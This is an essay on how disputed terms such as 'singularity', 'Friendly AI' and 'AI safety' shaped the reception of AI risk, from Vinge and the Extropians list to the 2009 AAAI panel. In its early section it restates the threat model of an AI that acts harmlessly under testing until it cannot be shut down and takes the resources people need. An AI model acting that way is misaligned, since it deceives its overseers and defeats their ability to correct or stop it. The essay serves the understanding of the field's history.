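# How disputes over terms shaped the reception of AI risk

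## What the disputed terms mean and how a name can affect a field

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have argued since the 1990s about what to call their subject. In 2012 a potential supporter of the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, asked an AI researcher whether the group was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technology, which the institute's case did not rely on.

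The critique may well have been sound, but it addressed someone else's position. Most of the subject's terms have caused similar confusion at some point, including "superintelligence", "AI safety", "alignment", "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence". Researchers, journalists, companies and governments have used these terms in more than one sense, and people have blamed the terms for driving allies away or credited them with winning new ones. Some of that blame and credit is probably fair, but it is hard to demonstrate.

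### The worry behind the words

The basic worry is that a machine could endanger people through indifference, without hating them. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues make this argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short paper for the Singularity Institute. Suppose engineers build a system that plans and does research far better than any person and pursues whatever goal its design gave it. More energy, raw material and computing power would help with almost any goal, and people need some of the same resources to stay alive. If the goal gives human life no weight, the system has a reason to take those resources and no reason to leave people enough of them. Testing might not catch the problem early, because the system would best serve its goal by acting harmlessly until its makers could no longer shut it down.

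"AI risk" refers to the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Many AI researchers have thought the argument for this risk confused. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that when the term "alignment" came into use, many colleagues doubted that the problem was real, or found it silly to talk about AI systems having goals of their own.

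### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can handle the range of intellectual tasks people can, though nobody has settled how many tasks or how well. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the word already had this meaning when the US government began applying it to all AI.

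An *intelligence explosion* is one way the first kind of machine could lead to something far beyond it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures that would determine the speed of this process. Each improvement makes the next round of research more powerful, but the easiest improvements come first and then run out. They expected the process to be quick. They also suspected that powerful AI would need new insights in software, not just faster chips, so a critique of technology curves missed their argument.

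An *existential risk*, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The remaining three terms name kinds of work. *AI safety* is work to prevent harm from AI, though some people use the term for all harms and others mainly for catastrophic ones. *AI ethics* is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, usually ones already in use, such as software that screens job applicants. *Alignment* is the work of making AI pursue the goals it should.

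That last definition hides a disagreement about whose goals count. Krueger distinguishes an AI that behaves as its user intends from one that acts according to a person's values. A translation app only needs to translate on request, but an agent that acts for someone without waiting for instructions needs a much fuller grasp of what that person cares about, and small errors in it could matter a great deal. Neither sense covers competence, since a system can fail at a task because it lacks the skill. Research communities add to the confusion when they use the same words with different motivations and scope, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) observes of "alignment" in particular.

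### How a name can hurt or help

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read and whom they work with, as well as who counts as an expert to outsiders and whom politicians invite to speak. On their account, any harm from a concept comes indirectly, through decisions about which research to prioritise and which advisers to hear, and a name is often the first thing a busy decision-maker learns about where a field begins and ends.

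A name can do damage through *capture*, when a better-known group gives a term a new meaning that displaces the first. The 2012 reply is one case. Another appears in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The journalist had interviewed Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, in 2008, and admits that the conversation went badly because of a false assumption that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

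Fields can disagree about who captured a word. From the perspective of engineers in defence and other safety-critical fields, the people worried about AI captured "safety", which had a settled meaning in those fields long before AI researchers adopted it. These engineers use it to mean the protection of lives, the environment and critical assets, and they assess it for a particular system in a particular setting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI researchers have blurred this meaning with "alignment" and with limits on what a model can do, and that the new usage may contradict the old one.

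*Stigma* occurs when people reject a term because of the people or ideas they associate with it, even if they understand what the speaker means. A professor could follow the argument for an intelligence explosion, find it interesting, and still not want the word "singularity" on a CV. Explaining a term more clearly helps with capture but does little to reduce stigma.

*Dilution* happens when people apply a term to so many activities that it no longer identifies the original concern. The usual cause is the term's popularity, and it can happen even if nobody rejects the term. If "AI safety" covers preventing driverless car crashes, offensive chatbot replies and human extinction, a company can truthfully report a large safety budget without revealing whether any of it goes toward preventing extinction.

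A broad name can help a field by making it easier for people to join. Someone who works on reliable software or on biased algorithms can join an "AI safety" project without first accepting a theory about superintelligence. A precise name can also help, because it keeps the aim clear enough for members, critics and funders to tell whether a given piece of work serves it. "AI existential safety", a narrower term for work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, does this well for such a short name.

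It is hard for a name to avoid both dilution and stigma. A broad name lets allies in, but it also lets the meaning spread. A precise name guards against that, but it invites stigma because people first meet the strangest-sounding part of the case, extinction. A new term might escape old associations for a while, but few people will recognise it. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, a study that randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms, recommends keeping "climate change" and "global warming" because the public may respond less to unfamiliar terms.

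Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. The term would then cover work on bias and privacy as well as work on large-scale terrorism or uncontrollable AI agents, and funders would judge each project on its merits. People whose concern is extinction would lose a word for it, but this would not trouble Harding and Kirk-Giannini much, since they also oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any label. So part of the dispute is over which harms deserve priority and who should work together, and a change of name would not settle that.

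### What counts as evidence that a word mattered

Dated archives are the plainest kind of evidence. An old mailing-list message, a saved web page or a published paper can establish who used a word, when and in what sense. Such records can also disprove an origin story that people have been repeating from memory, but they rarely show why anyone listened.

Evidence about motives has to come from the reasons people gave. When the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI said in its announcement that universities and research organisations tend to have very general names, and that the new name reflected a shift towards technical research. This explanation is good evidence of how the institute wanted to appear and reasonable evidence of what it was thinking, but it is not evidence that the change worked. Any organisation explaining its own rebranding also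 has an incentive to leave out the awkward parts. The interviewer's confession about 2008 deserves more weight because it comes from the audience and reflects badly on the person making it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides how they use a word in practice. They argue that many AI safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. A definition on an organisation's website therefore has to be checked against what the organisation does.

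Only an experiment that changes the wording and holds everything else fixed can isolate the effect of a word. The model case again comes from climate research. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked more than 2,200 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, using one of the two terms at random. Among Republicans, 44.0% of those asked about "global warming" believed it was real, compared with 60.2% of those asked about "climate change". Democrats' answers barely differed, at 86.9% and 86.4%. The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 percentage points for "global warming" and 26.2 for "climate change".

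Even this test changed more than the name. The "global warming" version asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up", while the other asked whether it had been "changing", which is an easier claim to accept. Some of the 16-point difference among Republicans may therefore come from the change in the question rather than the label. Most of the AI vocabulary has the same problem, since "superintelligence" and "AGI", or "safety" and "ethics", do not mean quite the same thing. Schuldt and colleagues also caution that their sample did not represent the American public, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

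Experiments on words for AI have given mixed results. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, among them "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "robot", with no further description, and asked how complex, familiar or controllable the thing was. In a second study, 622 people read a few sentences about a decision at work, such as the grading of an employee's customer calls. Some participants read that a human manager made the decision, and the rest read the same story about a system under one of six names. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

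In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that human-like language in longer texts had little or no effect on readers' views of AI. They prepared two versions of ordinary articles about language models and recommendation systems, one in which the models "behave in ways" that surprise theorists and one in which they "exhibit patterns". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame for AI's harms, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a change.

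The two findings fit together if a label matters most when people have little else to go on, which is roughly what Langer and colleagues suggest about studies like theirs. Their participants were given a word, or a word and a short story, while those of Hou and colleagues were given seven or eight pages. A donor skimming a website is closer to the participants in the Langer study, and so was the AI researcher of 2012, who had apparently not read the institute's summary of its own case. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments recorded the immediate reactions of paid survey participants, whereas a professor or a legislator's adviser meets a term over years, among colleagues, with a reputation to protect. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session misses.

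Many claims about names rest on the fact that a group changed its vocabulary and more people took it seriously a few years later. This is weak evidence, because AI kept improving while the names changed, and the improvement brought money and political attention. Krueger's account of "alignment" shows how misleading the timing can be. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a list of English fruit names with their French translations, it would supply the next translation, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Developers used alignment techniques to turn it into a product that did. Problems that many researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field "almost overnight", in Krueger's words, and those researchers began to use the term themselves. A chart of how often "alignment" appeared in papers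 would show a steep rise, which could be wrongly credited to the choice of word.

Timing is stronger evidence of a name's effect when the technology stays the same, as when two groups make similar arguments under different names in the same year, or one audience changes its response within weeks of a renaming. A reaction that mentions the word itself is stronger still. The 2012 reply links a misunderstanding to a single word about as clearly as any real case is likely to, but it doesn't show whether the researcher would have found the institute's actual argument any more convincing.

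## How "singularity" came to mean several things, 1993 to 2007

The AI researcher who replied to the Singularity Institute in 2012 with a critique of Kurzweil's curves was using "singularity" in the sense that most people knew by then. The institute had taken its name from an older sense, which came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Yudkowsky later described it as a loss that the word's once narrow meaning had been joined by others. The archives of the mailing lists he wrote for show that people were using the word in several senses years before Kurzweil's best-known book, which contradicts part of his account.

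### What Vinge meant

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from AI research, but also from large computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. Once such minds were driving research, he expected them to set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Vinge called this a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded", much as the equations of physics break down at the centre of a black hole.

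Vinge doubted that either physical confinement or built-in rules would keep a superhuman mind both safe and competitive, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He also thought competition between countries and companies made the singularity nearly impossible to prevent, so people could at most influence how it began.

In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online discussion, Vinge dated his first use of the word to a 1982 meeting of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge acknowledged an earlier use in the 1993 essay, which quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential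 singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The earliest use that Vinge could find is therefore closer to the sense Kurzweil later popularised than to Vinge's own.

### The mailing lists and the 1998 discussion

Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, run by the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. Its contributors included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick.

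Two narrower lists followed. *LIST: Singularitarians* describes a restricted list, launched in March 1999, whose members wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Its charter ruled out "discussion of the Singularity proper". Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, was named after "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future was. Its organisers explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". These rules were sensible for people who wanted to get on with the work, but they also meant that the most committed users of the word "singularity" spent little time agreeing on its meaning.

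In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one claim properly. He tried to settle the matter by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Most of the thirteen were list regulars or science fiction writers. I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who were invited but did not comment.

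Hanson himself objected to the predicted speed. He expected progress to slow as the easy improvements ran out, and chips were one of his examples. Computers had made chip designers much more capable, but the design problems had also become harder, so chips were not improving any faster. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, added that even a brilliant machine would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and he expected a surge instead of a singularity. Hanson argued in a message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), that the whole disagreement was about timing, since most people could accept such changes over a billion years, but Vinge expected them within a few years.

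Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who would later write the book *Superintelligence*, was more troubled by the word. He thought it combined at least three claims: that technological progress would become almost vertical, that someone would create superintelligence, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. If the first two proved true and the third false, it was unclear whether a singularity would have occurred. Bostrom regretted that people had made unpredictability part of the definition, since anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. This was a serious problem for a word that people were using to discuss AI risk. He thought prediction was possible, because the makers of a superintelligence would give it its values, which would shape what it did. A machine might even devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he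 found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, feared that the mathematical overtones of "singularity" would attract people with apocalyptic leanings, and hoped it was not too late to switch to a name like "the transcendence". Vinge conceded that the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something became infinite, which he had never meant. He quite liked "the transcendence", though he noticed it had its own religious associations, but the name did not catch on.

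The attempt to stick to one meaning broke down within days. In a message headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) protested that he had specified Vinge's concept "exactly to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people". An hour later Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the Singularity was a real event that happens to a civilisation. Vinge had noticed it, not invented it, so what he had in mind did not matter. Yudkowsky had a point, since a forecast can be right even if the first person to make it was vague. But when people disagree about the features of the future event a word refers to, everyone can attach their own forecast to the word, and a critic who refutes one version will be told that the real Singularity is something else. Vinge finally summarised his claim in two sentences, saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued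 for some years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up, concluding that the word meant little more than big changes after superhumans arrive.

### The word goes back to infinity

By the end of 1999 the confusion had reached the press. Michael Swaine, a columnist for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, defined the Singularity by how fast change was coming and how this made prediction fail. The magazine published a letter of correction from Yudkowsky in March 2000. Yudkowsky (2001) reposted the letter to the Extropians, in *Re: What is the singularity?*, when the question came up among them.

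In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Physicists applied the word to the centre of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite and their models fail. According to Yudkowsky, Vinge borrowed the idea that the models fail, but not the idea of infinity. Other futurists then tried to calculate a date for the singularity, most famously by working out when computers would match the brain's processing power, and people began to associate the word with graphs.

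Infinity returned when people asked what would happen next. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while humans do the research. Once AIs running on those computers take over, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, which means that, on paper, an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky admitted to being one of those who had "half-seriously" speculated along these lines. In the last step, people applied the word to any curve that goes to infinity, including one for world population that did so in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence. (An ordinary exponential curve, the kind Kurzweil drew, never reaches infinity. It keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every date.)

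The letter did not settle the matter even among the Extropians. That same evening, in *RE: What is the singularity?*, Lee Corbin (2001) said that he had always taken "Singularity" with a capital letter to mean "a few moments of truly global transformation on Earth", and used a small "s" for a lesser event in which a single entity leaps ahead. He also quoted with approval another member's working definition, Michael Butler's, that a singularity is when "everything seems to be happening at once". Corbin recognized that none of these meanings matched Vinge's very well, but thought "there may be no going back".

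These messages fit poorly with Yudkowsky's later account. He says on his website that the term had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute was founded in 2000. That meaning did exist, but it was one of several in use. That same year, *Dr. Dobb's* printed his letter complaining that people often used the term in the wrong sense, and Hanson had complained about the elephant two years earlier. In the letter, Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with first using the word about the future, although Vinge had pointed to von Neumann.

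### Yudkowsky's case against Kurzweil

Kurzweil, a successful inventor who had worked on optical character recognition and speech recognition, reached far more people than the lists did. In his essay *The Singularity* for the online magazine Edge, he wrote that humanity was entering a new era and said, "I call it 'the Singularity'". Broderick (2002), in *RE: the organizational invariance principle*, was annoyed that Kurzweil had not mentioned Vinge, and remarked that he himself had recently driven a self-powered vehicle which he called "a bicycle", though he added that he respected Kurzweil's publicity work. Broderick had a small stake in the matter, because he had been promoting his own name for the event, "the Spike", since 1997.

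The difference in meaning became explicit in June 2002, when Vinge and Kurzweil took questions in an online chat. The moderator introduced the singularity as both the rapid growth of technology and the superhuman machine it would lead to. Kurzweil said he expected machines to match and far exceed human intelligence by 2029, then added, "But that's not the Singularity". In his view, such machines were only the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially, until by the mid-2040s it would appear to "tear the fabric of human understanding". Yudkowsky asked from the audience how superintelligence could arrive more than a decade before that point. Kurzweil answered that the machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with other technologies.

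Yudkowsky set out his objections a few days later on SL4, in reply to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had defended Kurzweil. Goertzel had argued that Kurzweil was working hard to help people understand the Singularity, surely in part to nudge it in a better direction, one less polluted by fear and incomprehension. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, answered that Kurzweil was selling ordinary technological progress under the Singularity's "brand name". In Kurzweil's world, he argued, industry eventually produces superhuman AI as it does other products, then continues at the pace it would have had anyway. His best evidence came from a recent conference, where he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had called them "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". Moore's law is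 the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

He also charged that Kurzweil could not admit that anyone might make a difference. If a person's efforts could improve the outcome, then the outcome could go badly without them, which would weaken an argument based on the curves being inevitable. The chat gives this some support. When a programmer asked which projects to join, Kurzweil replied that the Singularity would emerge from thousands of small advances and that there was no single study of it. Yudkowsky asked what the guests would tell the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil questioned whether there would be such a clear threshold, then suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge said that "time-constrained arms races would be most likely to end in hellish disasters".

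Kurzweil expected more than "ordinary progress". He thought technology would transform human life and people would have to merge with it to keep up, and he warned in the same chat about engineered pathogens and self-replicating machines. But he left out the particular danger that Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind. He treated superintelligences as an outgrowth of human civilisation, and expected them to honour their human forebears and act as their "transcendent servants". Someone who learned the word from Kurzweil would have little reason to think it named a threat. This is a fairly clear case of capture, even though Kurzweil's sense has a respectable precedent in von Neumann's use.

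Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded that Kurzweil was "probably a net benefit". The popular version was "safe, sanitized, comparatively unalarming", and people who liked it might search for "Singularity" and find the Singularity Institute. He refused to help spread it because he thought it dishonest to promote ideas he knew to be "attractive but untrue". The benefit was a guess, as he gave no figures for how many people had found the institute that way or how many had assumed it shared Kurzweil's view and looked no further.

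Others wanted to replace the word. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton argued that it was wrong to people who knew the mathematics, because the path through such a change would be continuous, and meaningless to everyone else. He suggested something like "blind corner". Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that a rapidly self-improving machine could make the change so abrupt that people could later name the 75.8 hours in which it happened. Readers suggested "tipping point" and "technological phase change", and Broderick again proposed "the Spike".

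### The 2005 book and the three schools

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such ideas, called it "probably now the standard introductory text" on the subject. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* reported that the paperback was selling about as well on Amazon as *The Great Gatsby*. It also reported that Kurzweil had announced a Singularity University, backed by Google, where a nine-week summer programme cost $25,000.

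Older definitions of "singularity" survived Kurzweil's book, but, more importantly, the word now brought to mind Kurzweil, his dates and the rest of his programme. KQED's writer understood the Singularity as the time when computers become smart enough to build even smarter computers, which is Good's idea, but presented it as the subject of Kurzweil's book. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil said that the metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside, and that nothing had to become infinite. That is close to Vinge's language. *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, responded to a package of superintelligent AI, molecular robots, uploaded brains and eternal life, which he thought possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts supposed. Even Goertzel, who had been debating these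 questions on SL4 for years, put Kurzweil's book in the title of a 2007 article for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which Proulx (2007) summarised.

In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to take the package apart. He divided the believers into three schools:

- **Accelerating Change**, Kurzweil's school, holds that technology feeds on itself and speeds up along curves smooth enough to forecast from.
- **Event Horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future much harder, or even impossible, to foresee.
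- **Intelligence Explosion**, the school of Good and Yudkowsky, rests on the feedback loop that Good proposed in 1965.

The three schools are compatible in their modest forms, and Vinge's 1993 essay contains something of each, but their bold forms contradict one another. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one human brain and, about a decade later, that of a thousand brains. This forecast assumes that superhuman minds arriving in the meantime would neither change the pace of progress nor make the outcome unpredictable. Yudkowsky complained, in a passage saved on the bookmarking site Pearltrees, that people had mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". Some readers of second-hand reports came away with a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which a group of nerds expects some enormous unspecified event.

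The division is clear and resembles the one Bostrom had drawn nine years earlier, so good distinctions were available, but people outside the lists had no particular reason to learn them. Yudkowsky's website eventually advised readers to "forget the word", because it had acquired "unsavory connotations" and because the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. His reasons were stigma as well as capture, and he went back to Good's "intelligence explosion". The institute kept "Singularity" in its name until 2013.

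### "Friendly AI"

The choice between these meanings had practical consequences. If machines improve gradually, people can test them, regulate them and correct mistakes, but if the first machine able to redesign itself soon surpasses everyone, its goals may determine the future, and someone has to get them right beforehand. Yudkowsky called that task "Friendly AI".

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work for the Singularity Institute, defined "Friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems able to make plans in the real world. Because this included systems far beyond human ability, he ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He explained that the term referred to behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, and that it did not require copying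 human feelings of friendship into a machine. In later work he said that he capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish his term from the ordinary word, though the two sound the same in speech.

The book does not reduce Friendliness to a list of rules. Yudkowsky imagined a country in which two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would pick whichever side was safer. He also discussed an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Sceptics used such cases to show that any short definition of Friendliness would fail. Yudkowsky replied that the cases work only because every listener can already tell that the result is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might avoid such results. Goertzel supplied a blurb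 calling the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the Singularity Institute's approach in a message to SL4, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). He argued that a machine must connect words to experience, and have some values to guide its learning, before it can understand a goal stated in language, so a "friendliness supergoal" would come too late. He proposed rewarding the machine for human happiness, which it could recognise from faces, voices and body language. He also wanted the government to regulate AI like any dangerous technology, by requiring designers to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe, and he accused the institute of wanting no regulation at all. Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted, thought the main dispute was over speed. In his view,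 Hibbard's safeguards made sense if AI arrived gradually, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a sudden leap. Goertzel expected something in between and did not find that very reassuring.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky was drafting a paper that used one of Hibbard's earlier proposals as a warning. He suggested that a machine rewarded for smiling faces might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, called the example inconsistent because it assumed a system clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, but said the difficulty was whether it would sort them into "good" and "bad" the way its makers wanted. He compared the case to an army program meant to detect tanks in photographs that learned to separate cloudy days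 from sunny ones instead. Both rules fitted the training pictures, and more intelligence would not have revealed which one the trainers meant. Hibbard thought it would, because people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and a machine rewarded for matching that agreement would learn it. By then he had abandoned the part of his proposal that fixed the recognition of happiness in advance, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work instead.

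In the same exchange, Yudkowsky also conceded that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics, although some of its criticisms of other methods still held. By 2006, "Friendly AI" named a problem, and Yudkowsky had given up his original solution to it.

Other people continued to use "Friendly AI" as the name of that solution, or of whatever design Yudkowsky currently favoured. In 2002 Goertzel had called it "one particular approach" to giving AI morality. In 2006 he used the term for powerful AI that is beneficent towards humans, but contrasted it with his own plan to guide AI by more abstract aims such as compassion, growth and choice. He thought Friendly AI was very likely unachievable, though not a bad thing to pursue.

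*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a LessWrong forum post from around the time the Singularity Institute changed its name, argues that insiders used the term inconsistently. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had written that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". But the institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, and it would be odd to call that incoherent. His remark made sense only if he meant something narrower, such as a machine that pursues an idealised version of human values. Similarly, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom defined Friendly AI as AI "designed to be of low risk", but then used the term as if it meant AI with a particular kind of goal.

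According to the post, the danger was that people could switch between the two senses instead of making an argument. Nearly everyone wants AI to be beneficial, and a reader who agrees with that may seem to have endorsed one contested way of achieving it. One commenter suspected that this was the purpose of the term. Another replied that people can know what they want from software long before anyone knows how to write it, which is a fair defence of the broad sense but does not excuse switching between the two. Muehlhauser answered that his forthcoming article with Bostrom, "Why We Need Friendly AI", was too short to resolve the confusion. Within a few years, most researchers were talking about "aligned AI" instead.

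## Why many academics dismissed the singularity, 2008 to 2012

While Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about Friendly AI on mailing lists, most academics who had heard of the subject knew it as "the singularity", usually in Kurzweil's sense. Between 2008 and 2012, engineers, AI researchers and philosophers responded to it in print, many of them dismissively. The word may have put them off, or they may have understood the claims and thought them wrong. They wrote enough to make both explanations worth testing.

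### "The rapture of the geeks"

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an international society of engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, began with the human wish to escape death. The writer explained that many believers expected to upload their minds into computers within a few decades and so never die. This was why people also called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks", after the event in which, some Christians believe, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The writer mentioned that some versions "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff" but hardly discussed them, and then complained that the debate had "too much fixation on death avoidance".

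The editors had mostly looked for contributors who had not taken a side, and they gave Vinge the last word. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were confident that consciousness would one day arise in a machine, but less confident that anyone alive at the time would live to be uploaded. The science writer John Horgan was harsher, and called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog reposted. Horgan found the yearning behind it understandable in a world facing terrorism, poverty and climate change.

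The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized forecasts that extrapolated from past trends. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008) gives the example of brain interfaces, through which people could send a computer two bits a minute in 2002 and forty in 2006. If that trend continued, the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But sending those bits took intense concentration, and Nordmann argued that nobody could remove that limit without knowing far more about how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain. He also complained that such forecasts diverted public debate from problems that technology was already causing.

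These are fair objections to Kurzweil's method, but they barely apply to Good's argument, which doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend. An engineer who had read Nordmann could reasonably think the singularity had been refuted without having encountered the version that worried Vinge and Yudkowsky.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) took up the subject in the same year. Vinge had first used the word at its 1982 meeting. AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but not Vinge, Kurzweil or anyone from the Singularity Institute. After several months of emails and phone calls, members met on 21 and 22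 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities, how this might disrupt society, and what researchers could do in advance to improve the outcome. It also wanted "a review and response" to fears that people would lose control of computers. It mentioned Good's work on the intelligence explosion and Vinge's on the singularity as sources of those fears, alongside popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

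That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. The report divided popular expectations into utopia and catastrophe. It put the "technological singularity" under utopia, with Kurzweil as the example, and traced fears of catastrophe to novels and films about robots. The report doesn't name Good or Vinge. Vinge, a mathematician, had used "singularity" for an event that might end in human extinction, so his view had no obvious place in either category.

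The panel's subgroup on these questions proposed telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Horvitz and Selman did not give this explanation, and came closest when they remarked that AI researchers openly found progress in their field "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a reason to expect powerful AI later, but it is little evidence about whether people could control it when it came. The mood among researchers had changed a good deal by 2015.

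Still, the panel did think some of the long-term questions worth studying. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and a breakdown of the forms it could take, so that technical work could estimate how likely and how dangerous each one was. There was wider support for research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, so as to avoid surprises. The other two subgroups had more immediate concerns:

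- **Misuse.** Criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studies a person or an organisation for a long time and then acts in secret. The panel knew of no such case but wanted defensive research to start before there was one.
- **Working with people.** Machines should be able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back to a person smoothly. AI could also help protect privacy.
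- **Law and ethics.** It was unclear who would be liable when a system that chose medical treatments or military targets did something costly and unforeseen. Members also wondered about machines that display feelings they do not have.

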